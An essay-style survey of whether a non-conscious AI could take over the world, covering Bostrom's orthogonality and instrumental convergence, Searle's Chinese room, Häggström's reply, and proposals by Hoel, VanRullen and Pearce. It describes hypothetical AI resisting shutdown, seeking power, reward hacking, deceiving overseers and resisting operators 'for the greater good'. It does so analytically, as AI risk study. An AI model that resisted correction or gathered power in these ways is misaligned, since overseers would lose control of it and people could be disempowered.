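# Could an AI without consciousness take over the world? Goals, world models, self-improvement and the weight of small probabilities

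## What is the takeover argument, and where does consciousness enter it?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future that people did not grant and cannot take back. Humans could go extinct, or they could live on but no longer decide anything important. Science fiction has used the idea for about a century, but academic argument about it is more recent. Much of that argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in the 2000s that a capable machine could become dangerous even if no one designed it to be hostile. Leading AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have since voiced similar concerns, and philosophers have begun to examine the argument premise by premise.

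A takeover seems to require something that wants power and understands how to get it. Many people doubt that a machine with no inner life could want or understand anything, and conclude that it poses no risk of takeover. Others think only its behaviour matters. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, treats the question of sentience as "completely irrelevant" to the danger. People disagree partly because they use the word "conscious" to mean several things.

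### Four things that are easy to confuse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the takeover argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a popular book. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of its online supplement, uses a pet dog to distinguish three meanings of "conscious". Someone who asks whether Rover is conscious may want to know whether he understands what he is doing or only follows instincts, whether he has a picture of himself, or whether he really feels lonely when he yowls for his owner. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word only in the third sense, in which a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system.

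Intelligence is distinct from consciousness. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines it as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A goal-directed system selects actions for the outcomes they lead to, and changes them when circumstances change. A self-modelling system has a model of its own workings and situation, and can use this model to predict what it will do or what will happen to it.

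Everyday cases show that these can occur separately. A newborn with colic presumably feels a great deal but cannot plan, so experience can occur without much intelligence. A weather-forecasting program predicts storms better than any person could unaided, but it does not try to change the weather. A car's navigation system picks a route based on when it will get the driver home, and picks another if a road closes. That makes it goal-directed in a small way, though hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything. A phone that estimates its remaining battery life and dims the screen to extend it has a crude model of itself, again presumably without experience.

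Intelligence and consciousness are separate in a phone, but they may still occur together in a very capable machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two are independent in principle. It also finds that the features that theories treat as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those a system needs for general intelligence. On some theories, then, AI becomes a stronger candidate for consciousness as it becomes more capable. The paper's illustrative assessments of current language models run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the theory and the reading of the evidence. The range shows how much the answer depends on those assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability that the models are conscious. Asking whether an AI without consciousness could take over therefore assumes that a system could be very capable and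 have no experience, which nobody has established.

### The argument in five steps

Writers set out the takeover argument in different ways. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces it to three claims: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will probably be very bad for us, and systems with such goals would end up controlling the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces, has six premises and begins further back, with the claim that building powerful artificial agents will become possible and affordable. For the dispute about consciousness it helps to divide the argument like this:

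1. AI systems pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals conflict with ours.
3. The systems model the world well enough to plan.
4. Their capability grows faster than people can respond.
5. They can win control.

Step 1 seems to involve very little psychology. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model, a program that learns from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, is not much of an agent by itself, but developers turn it into one by building software around it. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model produces a plan, and the software carries it out and returns the results to the model, which revises the plan. Such systems can replace paid labour,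 so building them can be profitable.

The objection from consciousness concerns the "goals" and "beliefs" in Tarsney's description. The philosopher John Searle denied that machines have motives, and on that view these terms are only figurative. Grace raises a doubt that doesn't depend on experience, which is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat is at the bottom of the scale, and a system that kept a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire would be near the top. Grace suggests that businesses may well prefer something in between, because a system that does its job predictably is easier to work with than one that looks for strange new ways of doing it.

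Step 2 is about misalignment. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers, or humanity at large, want. Grey and Segerie (2025) stress in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this can happen whatever the developers intended. Small examples are easy to find. Thorstad mentions a system that learned to put a bucket over its head because experimenters rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. Another system learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but doubts that they scale up to what a takeover requires, which is a system that cares so little about people that it would accept permanently disempowering them to achieve its goal.

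Beliefs about consciousness also matter at this step. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes an AI that believes itself conscious and accepts a utilitarian morality, in which the best outcome is the one with the most well-being. Such an AI might conclude that it ought to favour AIs in all circumstances, even if that meant killing every human. The paper proposes building AI that is provably non-conscious and knows it, but concedes that other safety problems would remain. Because the danger comes from the AI's belief that it is conscious, a system with no experience might act the same way if it held that belief mistakenly.

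To plan, a system has to predict the effects of its actions. Step 3 concerns its world model, which is whatever lets it make those predictions. At this step, the objection from consciousness is that a machine without experience understands nothing, and so could not form a workable plan against people who do understand. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a human arm needs blood to work but a robot arm doesn't, and that experience may likewise be part of how people think without being part of how every capable system must think. The analogy shows that we can't simply infer from the human case, but whether experience is like blood in this respect is still in dispute. A more practical objection to step 3 is that, even if prediction is enough, the world models of actual AI systems are too limited for a plan on the scale of a takeover.

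Step 4 matters because gradual progress would let people watch weaker AI systems misbehave and fix the cause before stronger ones arrive. They may not have time if AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, in his annotated list of *papers on AI and computation*, describes a 2010 article of his as an attempt to make the argument for a rapid explosion philosophically rigorous. He still thought the argument held up pretty well after 26 commentaries on the article. Critics of this step expect slow growth, for instance because each improvement is harder to make than the last.

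An AI system's dependence on people matters at step 5. People make the chips it runs on and power and repair the buildings that house them, so a system that turned against its suppliers would put its own operation at risk. It would also need particular skills. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among the abilities that could put a system outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

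Some of these objections would last longer than others. If goals or understanding require experience, a machine without consciousness cannot attempt a takeover, however capable it becomes. The objections based on limited world models, slow growth and dependence on people are matters of degree, and each could weaken as the technology develops.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Defenders of the argument usually rely on two theses to explain why an AI's goals might conflict with ours, and why the conflict would be over power. Bostrom stated both in their standard form in 2012.

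The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. The usual illustration comes from an earlier paper by Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would not lead it to reject that goal, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means, and that skill can serve any end. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible and leaves open which ones developers will produce.

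In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that the takeover argument applies to language models. Heylighen argues that these models absorb human values from the same text that supplies their knowledge, and that any intelligence without values to identify what is relevant would have too many options to consider. Intelligence may need values to judge relevance, but a system could use human values for this without being motivated by them, much as a fraudster can know what victims care about without sharing their concerns.

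Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any purpose. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, makes the case with a chess-playing robot. A robot that chooses its actions for the sake of playing chess will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would also have reason to improve itself, protect its goal from alteration and acquire resources. Bostrom lists five such instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

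The paperclip maker shows where this could lead, even if the system starts with no ill will towards anyone. People contain matter that it could turn into paperclips, and they might try to change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips. So it resists them, and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A modest goal is not automatically safe either. Bostrom notes that a system built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided its goals gave it no reason to stop.

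None of this reasoning refers to feelings. Omohundro called the shared goals "drives", but Bostrom objected to the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. Few people have a drive to fill out a tax return, but most do it to avoid trouble. Bostrom thinks of a machine's reasons for self-preservation in the same way. The orthogonality thesis is meant to cover even systems with no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and adds that this leaves open whether it is conscious.

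Some critics think the chess robot is a misleading example. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only among the chess moves it searches, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider its own off switch. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but much less clearly true of an agent that developers have connected to the internet and told to get things done there.

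Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things, such as power, would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that a takeover requires the agent to go further and pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

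Tarsney partly defends Bostrom. He represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing them at random, and asks which options most such agents would choose. He finds that power is a convergent goal, but that this often predicts little, because we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that matters most for a takeover.

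### AI systems in late 2026

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are language models. Developers train them first to predict text and then by reinforcement, which makes them more likely to produce outputs and actions like those that scored well. Companies run these models as agents, often in teams that divide up a job, and the agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems were not yet able to cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they would become able to. The models have become considerably more capable since then.

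## Can an AI without consciousness have goals that lead it to seek power?

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are about systems that have goals. John Searle thought that computers have no goals, because he believed that goals require consciousness and that running a program does not produce it. If he was right, the takeover argument fails at its first step, which assumes that an AI can have goals.

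### Searle's case against Bostrom

In October 2014 the *New York Review of Books* published "What Your Computer Can't Know", Searle's review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they saw. But he argued that superintelligent computers could not set out to destroy us on their own initiative, because they have no beliefs, desires or motives to act on. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarizes this view by comparing computers to fires and nuclear reactions, which are dangerous when people misuse them but have no desires.

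Searle starts from a thought experiment he had published decades earlier in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. To the people outside, the symbols they send in are a story and some questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are his answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

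Searle directed his argument at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man ate his burnt hamburger before he stormed out of the restaurant. But he meant it to cover every program. He argued that a computer handles symbols by rule, as the man in the room does, so running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, syntax (the symbols and the rules for handling them) does not produce semantics (what the symbols mean).

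Many people reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Others suggest that his brain would then host a second mind that understands Chinese but whose knowledge he cannot access. Searle considered this reply desperate, and philosophers still disagree about it.

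The 2014 review also relies on a distinction that Ned O'Gorman explains in a critical essay in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as money or as marriages. Searle calls the second kind observer-relative and includes the computation that machines do. Woodruff, in *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, gives Searle's example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4. Inside the machine there are only changing voltages, and a person has to read them as a sum.

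In the philosopher Preston's reconstruction, Searle argues that syntax defines computation and is observer-relative, whereas whether a mental state has a meaning is a fact about that state, whatever observers think. So computation cannot be what gives the state its meaning. Searle applied the same reasoning to information in a reply to a letter in The New York Review of Books, writing that the information in a book or a temperature gauge depends on the conscious minds that use it. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2014) supported him in a letter to the same magazine, blaming much of the current talk about information and computation on a failure to distinguish what depends on observers from what doesn't. Applied to motives, Searle's argument suggests that a program's "goal" is something we read into it, much as we read the time into the position of a clock's hands.

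Searle argued that a machine without consciousness can't have motives. He denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess. In his view, Kasparov was playing because he was conscious that he was playing and that a knight threatened his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes his verdict that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle argued that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

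Searle thought machines could be conscious. He regarded brains as machines, and he thought people might one day build an artificial brain that duplicates whatever causes consciousness in a real one, as an artificial heart duplicates the pumping of blood. He also allowed that a computer might think for some reason other than its program. So even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it shows only that running a program is not enough for consciousness. To conclude that a particular AI is not conscious, we must also assume that nothing else about the machine makes it conscious.

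### A language model worked by hand

The philosopher Michael Huemer adapts the Chinese room to language models in his blog post *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* He imagines you in a room with a book of 175 billion numbers. A sheet with more numbers comes in through a slot. You multiply these by numbers in the book, add up the results and carry on for about a million years, until you have a new string of numbers to send back out. The numbers on the sheet encoded a message to a chatbot and the numbers you sent out encode its reply, but you understood neither the message nor the reply.

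A chatbot does the same arithmetic much faster, and Huemer sees no reason why speed should bring understanding. Even if the text described the colours of a sunset, a colour-blind person could do the sums without learning what the colours look like.

Huemer is more cautious than Searle about the future. He doesn't know what causes consciousness, so he can't rule out that someone will create it artificially. He also doesn't think that AI without consciousness is safe. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software detected her six seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late. A human driver who was watching the road would not have made that mistake, and Huemer worries about similar errors in software that controls weapons.

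He does not accept stories in which an AI decides to kill everyone. He thinks they depend on the AI literally having desires as we do, because software would be unlikely to arrive at such a complicated plan by accident. The Uber car that hit Herzberg, for example, failed to brake, but it did not swerve to follow her as she moved out of its way.

A reader commenting below the post objects that Huemer has confused consciousness with agency. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, already acts to win. The Uber accident is a poor guide to such systems because the car was failing at its task. A strong chess program wins by searching for moves that lead to a win, and we can expect it to win without assuming that it feels anything.

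The output of Huemer's room can have the same effects with or without understanding. The same numbers leave the slot whether a person, a computer or a team of monks does the sums. If the numbers encode a valid payment instruction to a bank, and a computer produces them fast enough to be useful, the bank transfers the money.

### Häggström's reply

The most direct answer to Searle is *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* by the mathematician Olle Häggström. He finds the Chinese room argument unconvincing but grants it in full to see what follows.

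Searle admitted that a computer program might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Suppose someone writes a program that duplicates a particular woman in this way, and Searle is right that the duplicate has no consciousness, beliefs or desires. It must still contain computational structures that correspond to her beliefs and desires, because those structures produce the matching behaviour. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, an idea he borrows from a 1994 paper by Todd Moody. The z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience.

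The woman can come to believe that Manchester United will win the league next year, or to want to wipe out humanity. Her duplicate can therefore form the corresponding z-belief or z-desire. Searle has to accept this or withdraw his admission.

Häggström offers chess programs as an example for readers who find brain duplicates too speculative. A program scores the position at the end of each line of play it works out, using a formula with adjustable values. It tunes these values by playing many fast games against versions of itself and favouring those that seem to win. As a result, it may give a high score to positions that combine certain pawn structures with doubled rooks on the c-file (both rooks in that column of the board). It will then tend to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to.

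In Häggström's terms, the program has a z-desire to win and has formed a further z-desire to double its rooks. Its choices and play are likewise z-choices and z-play. Adding the prefix doesn't change the program's moves or who wins the game.

Häggström then returns to Bostrom's paperclip maker. It z-understands that people will get in its way, so it may form a z-desire to get rid of them. He asks why a superintelligent program couldn't form this z-desire if existing programs can form z-desires about rooks without instructions. Searle could still insist that the machine doesn't really want us dead, but we would be in just as much danger.

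### Could Searle say that the behaviour would differ?

Häggström disputes almost none of Searle's premises. It may be true that the man in the room understands nothing, that computation is observer-relative and that a program's motives are never real. Häggström rejects only the inference that a machine without real motives poses no danger. That inference would hold if such a machine had to behave differently from one with real motives.

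The Chinese room doesn't help Searle here, because the example assumes that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle told Paul Almond in a 2009 interview that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being and have no mental life at all, though building one would be "difficult and perhaps impossible in practice". Almond contrasted him with Roger Penrose, who thinks that brains rely on physics that no computer can reproduce. Penrose could therefore argue that a computer would never manage the behaviour, but Searle could not, because he had accepted that it was possible in principle.

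Searle could have made a weaker, practical argument. In the same interview he said that animals need consciousness to feed, fight and flee, but not to digest food. If animals can't do those things without consciousness, machines that lack it might never match us. But this is an empirical claim about what engineers can build, and the Chinese room argument doesn't support it. Searle's own chess example is some evidence against it. He thought Kasparov had to be conscious to play chess, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being conscious of anything.

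The voltages in a computer's chips, and their effects on whatever the chips control, do not depend on anyone's interpretation. That would be true even if, as Searle might argue, there is no fact about what a program is aiming at because its goals exist only in our interpretation. His favourite comparison has a similar problem. He told Almond that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet and that a computer that simulates digestion cannot digest a pizza. Planning is different, because a good enough simulation of a person planning a route produces a route you can drive.

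Searle also wrote in the review that inner mental processes are what matter in building an artificial brain, and that behaviour produced by the wrong processes is irrelevant. That rule is sensible for someone who wants to create a mind, but the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that it is backwards for someone worried about danger. Self-driving cars can hurt people whether or not they are conscious, which is why Google worked so hard to make its own safe. Computers that ran the world economy would be far more dangerous. Hibbard also mentions computers that win approval by modifying the people who give it, which would be disastrous for those people even if the computers had no malice.

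MIRI's 2015 response to the review illustrates the point with a real case. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes and lost $440 million. The software was efficient at something its programmers had not intended. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a life-sized chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and would hardly consider whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

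Bostrom had anticipated the objection. MIRI points out that *Superintelligence* defines its subject in a way that is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and that Searle does not mention this. Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have genuine intentionality (thoughts that are really about something), but considered the question irrelevant to his book. Chalmers set the objection aside in the same way in 2010. He measured intelligence entirely by behaviour, and observed that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. One of the replies to Forumite (2022), *Searle vs Bostrom*, quotes this passage. In a later reply, after looking up the review, the same commenter complains that Searle generalises from one example, a laptop's spell-checker, to every possible computational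 system.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell explains why a system that makes good decisions could be dangerous without malice. If a system is maximising something that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a factory controller that is designed only to maximise output will pollute a river to any extent if doing so increases output even slightly. This explanation applies whether or not the controller has feelings.

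Writers on AI risk now tend to treat the matter as settled. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a "common misconception" that misaligned AI could pose a threat only if it were conscious. They argue that developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and that the systems do so whether or not they strategise consciously. This is a brief remark in a paper about rivalry between the United States and China, and it adds little to Häggström's earlier argument. It addresses Searle's inference but not the possibility that some strategies are beyond a system without experience. MIRI left that possibility open, conceding that we don't understand consciousness well enough to rule out that an AI would need it to match our ability to plan.

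The chess program in Häggström's reply shows that software can form preferences that nobody wrote into it, but not that software is likely to form a preference for power, and a program that considers only chess moves will never form one. The reply therefore restores the possibility that Searle denied, but other arguments are needed to judge how likely it is.

### What a system needs in order to have a goal

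Whether a z-desire is simply a desire depends on what a goal requires. Searle thinks it requires consciousness. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung favours a much less demanding, "deflationary" notion, on which saying that a system has a goal means describing a certain pattern in its behaviour. He thinks this notion can cover both today's AI systems and much more powerful ones. By this standard, the chess program has the goal of winning because, in all sorts of positions, it picks the moves that tend to lead to a win.

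Dung draws his evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers write a reward function to score what the system does. He suggests that this function determines the system's final goal in the deflationary sense. Systems trained on video games, for example, sometimes discover a trick that earns points without playing the game as its designers intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely, and they can become extremely good at it. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, provided the rewards are not too rare to learn from, and that this is a practical counterpart of the orthogonality thesis. He leaves open whether this claim would still hold for the wide range of complex, real-world abilities that a superintelligence would have.

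Some training methods may not produce goals. Dung cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2022 that systems trained purely by supervised learning cannot, in principle, have goals. In supervised learning, a system learns to match examples of correct answers, such as labels for photographs. Even if Butlin is right, this would not limit the takeover argument much because, as Dung points out, developers also apply reinforcement learning to commercial language models.

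Finding out which goal a system has is harder than establishing that it has one. Rendall, Dung and their co-authors note that reinforcement rewards a system's behaviour, while the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The system that learned to open chests with keys appeared to be pursuing the chests until it had the chance to hoard keys. The reward function is therefore an uncertain guide to what a system will pursue in new circumstances, even if having a goal is only a matter of behaving in certain ways.

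Dung's notion of a goal seems to apply even to very simple devices. Searle complained in 1980 that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thought that such talk projects our own purposes onto our tools and proves nothing. That is a fair point about understanding, but a system that might seek power differs from the door in practice. If someone covers the door's sensor, the door stays shut. An agent with the goal of getting the door open would look for a key, ring the caretaker or try the window. Instrumental convergence requires this flexibility and some way of predicting that more power would help. Neither is a feeling, but whether a system could have enough of both without experience is a separate question.

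Dung also discusses a similar disagreement about morality. According to a strong form of moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung argues that this doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would behave well, because internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but the people will still be dead. Similarly, Searle's claim about real motives is about how to describe the machine's behaviour, and is no reason to expect different behaviour.

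### Would an AI that knew it was not conscious be safer?

More recently, Erik Hoel of the research nonprofit Bicameral Labs has accepted that an AI without consciousness could have goals, but argued that it would have less reason to fight for its own survival. His argument appears in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the proposal for provably non-conscious AI.

Hoel starts from the widely held view that consciousness makes a being matter morally for its own sake. On that view, an AI that knew it was provably non-conscious would also know that shutting it down does it no wrong. It could not cite its own welfare, justice or mistreatment as a reason to evade control or gather power. Hoel imagines it reasoning that since it is not conscious, it should just comply. If someone activated its internal representation of pain, he expects it would respond quite differently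 from an AI that thought it might really be suffering.

The AI's belief that it isn't conscious has to be justified, so Hoel proposes building "qualiaphobic" systems, to which theories of consciousness apply as poorly as possible. He does not recommend simply training an AI to say that it isn't conscious, citing preliminary concerns that this could encourage deception. His main reference point for such systems is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. The table might be astronomically large and seem intelligent, but almost nothing happens inside it that a theory of consciousness could apply to. Hoel suggests making AI systems work more like lookup tables, removing whatever might bind separate pieces of information into a single experience, and designing systems to fail the tests set by popular theories. An AI that knew how its developers had built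 it could then infer that it was probably not conscious.

A system can resist being switched off without thinking that it matters morally. Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker both resist because being switched off would keep them from achieving their goals. If the paperclip maker read a proof that it has no inner life, it would learn something about itself but nothing that bears on the number of paperclips. Dung's distinction between knowing what morality requires and caring about it also applies here. Hoel argues that being clear about who the real moral patients are would make an AI's goals more obvious and robust, but this works only if the AI already cares about moral patients.

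Hoel concedes in a footnote that a non-conscious AI might still have unselfish reasons to resist shutdown, such as the greater good. An AI devoted to human welfare could resist its operators if it was convinced they were about to make a terrible mistake, whether or not it was conscious. He also accepts that self-improving AI systems might become able to deceive us undetectably, that they might become too capable for our methods of control, and that people could use them for terrible purposes.

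The proposal still has a narrower benefit. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of arguments about rights, slavery and self-defence. A model that reasons in those terms might decide to resist its developers on the grounds that it deserves better. A well-founded belief that it is not conscious would remove that reason for conflict, but the model could still seek power as a means to its other goals. How much this would reduce the risk is unknown, because the proposed architectures are at an early stage. Hoel suggests measuring how a change of architecture affects a model's behaviour, and he acknowledges that the strongest versions may be too costly for the most capable models.

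### How consciousness could raise or lower the risk

Hoel's argument is about what an AI believes, but consciousness itself might also affect the risk. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate scales and argues that the danger depends, to a first approximation, on intelligence alone. He imagines a magic wand that makes an AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. Waving it over a system as intelligent as a cockroach would make the system conscious but no smarter, so it would threaten nobody.

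VanRullen's low opinion of the intelligence of AI systems at the time is now more dated than the rest of his argument. The wand example also applies to a very capable system, which would have the same abilities after the spell as before it. VanRullen quotes a similar thought experiment of Russell's. If you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, learning that it will also create a form of machine consciousness gives you no reason to change your prediction.

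This is only a first approximation, because consciousness could change a system's goals or turn out to be necessary for some of its abilities. VanRullen's first scenario, "alignment by consciousness", would lower the risk. Empathy, in the sense of sharing another being's feelings, seems to require having feelings, so a conscious AI might be reluctant to hurt people, in addition to any effect of its training. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen cites, calls computers without this capacity sociopaths. VanRullen claims only that the outcome is conceivable, and notes that humans, who are conscious, are responsible for nuclear weapons and global warming.

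This is nearly the reverse of Hoel's position. Hoel objects that nobody knows how to engineer a particular feeling such as motherly love, and that an AI with a pleasant life would have more to lose from being switched off. VanRullen sees another danger, that people who fail to recognise that an AI is conscious might mistreat it, and that an otherwise harmless system might then turn on them. Both arguments are speculative, and they partly concern different things. An AI could have rich experience and believe it had none, or have none and believe it did, so either the experience or the belief could have its effects without the other.

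In VanRullen's other scenario, "conscious supremacy", the risk rises with consciousness. VanRullen adapted the name from Ken Mogi, who suggested that some tasks might be far easier for conscious beings than for non-conscious ones. VanRullen lists several abilities that researchers have linked to consciousness, including forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and reasoning in general. If advanced forms of these abilities really depend on consciousness, AI systems without consciousness will stop improving before they reach superintelligence, whatever their goals. Searle's conclusion would then be roughly right, though for a different reason from his, at least for systems that needed those abilities to take over. But it would not stay reassuring for long, because companies competing to build more capable systems would have a strong incentive to make them conscious, and might do so without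 realising it.

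## Is there anything a non-conscious AI could not know or do?

In VanRullen's "conscious supremacy" scenario, an AI might have dangerous goals but lack abilities that only conscious beings possess. The philosopher David Pearce has defended a detailed version of this idea since 2012. He thinks that ordinary digital computers can never be conscious, and so could never understand people well enough to defeat them. In the slides for *Full-Spectrum Superintelligence*, Pearce calls such machines "idiots savants", brilliant at some tasks but ignorant of everything that experience reveals.

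### Pearce's argument

When you watch a football match, you see 22 players in a single scene, each with a shape, a colour and a direction of movement. But different groups of neurons respond to edges, colours and motion, and no one place in the brain combines their results. The binding problem is to explain how these scattered processes produce one experience.

In an interview, Vinding and Pearce (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, reduce Pearce's view to four steps:

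1. Our experience is unified.
2. The mind is nothing over and above the physical world.
3. So some physical state must be unified in the same way.
4. Only certain quantum states are unified in the right way.

Digital computers fail this test because their ones and zeros have to stay separate for a program to run. Pearce argues that even if each bit had its own "pixel" of experience, running a program would not merge the pixels into a mind. Faster chips or a better-connected network wouldn't merge them either. He compares this to the people of China, who would not become a single mind by holding hands.

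Many philosophers would reject the third step. They think a mind is unified by how its parts work together, much as a video-game character is one character even though the code that produces it is scattered through a computer's memory. Pearce replies that the character is unified only in the player's mind, and that the screen contains nothing but separate pixels.

*Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) connects this argument about consciousness to takeover. Anyone who dislikes a computer can switch it off at the mains. To prevent this, a hostile AI would have to watch people everywhere and persuade them, in real time, to protect its power supply. Pearce thinks it could not predict what they would do, however good its algorithms, because the problem is "computationally intractable", meaning the calculation would take far too long.

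### What patients lose when binding fails

Pearce calls binding a "computational superpower", and his evidence comes from people with brain damage who have partly lost it.

People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time. *Seeing without a Scene* (Rafal, 2024) describes a man who looked at a comb and a spoon, one in front of the other, and reported seeing either a comb or a spoon but never both. A woman with similar damage said that an opaque yellow water pitcher looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She had noticed its shape and its colour but combined them wrongly. The paper also quotes a report about a woman watching a film who saw the character she was looking at suddenly reel across the room, but never saw the other character who had thrown the punch.

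People with integrative agnosia see the parts of an object but have trouble grouping them into a whole. They may be able to copy a drawing, but only slowly and piece by piece, according to *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* (Haigh, Robinson and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested SM, a man who has had a similar condition since a road accident at the age of 18. He judges the length and orientation of lines normally and can name objects by touch, but he struggles to recognise faces or tell overlapping objects apart. *Intermediate, Wholistic Shape Representation in Object Recognition* reports that another agnosic patient, HJA, identified objects better from silhouettes than from line drawings, even though the drawings contained more detail.

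*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015) describes a woman who could no longer see movement, a condition called akinetopsia, after a brain haemorrhage in 1978. To her, people and cars were "suddenly here and then there". Tea was hard to pour because it looked frozen, like a glacier. She had great difficulty crossing roads, and she disliked talking to friends because their lips seemed to jump up and down. She still recognised things immediately when they stood still, and could judge how far away they were.

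These cases show how much we rely on combining information, but not that we have to experience the combination. Each patient lost some processing along with some experience, and either loss could explain the trouble. A robot that couldn't track moving liquid would spill the tea too. Rafal says, in terms an engineer could use, that the region damaged in simultanagnosia combines signals from the eyes with copies of the commands that move them, and predicts what the person will sense after acting. A rival diagnosis is impaired attention. Dalrymple, Barton and Kingstone (2013), in *A world unglued*, report general agreement that simultanagnosia involves it, and ask whether patients are limited in the number of objects or the area of space they can attend to.

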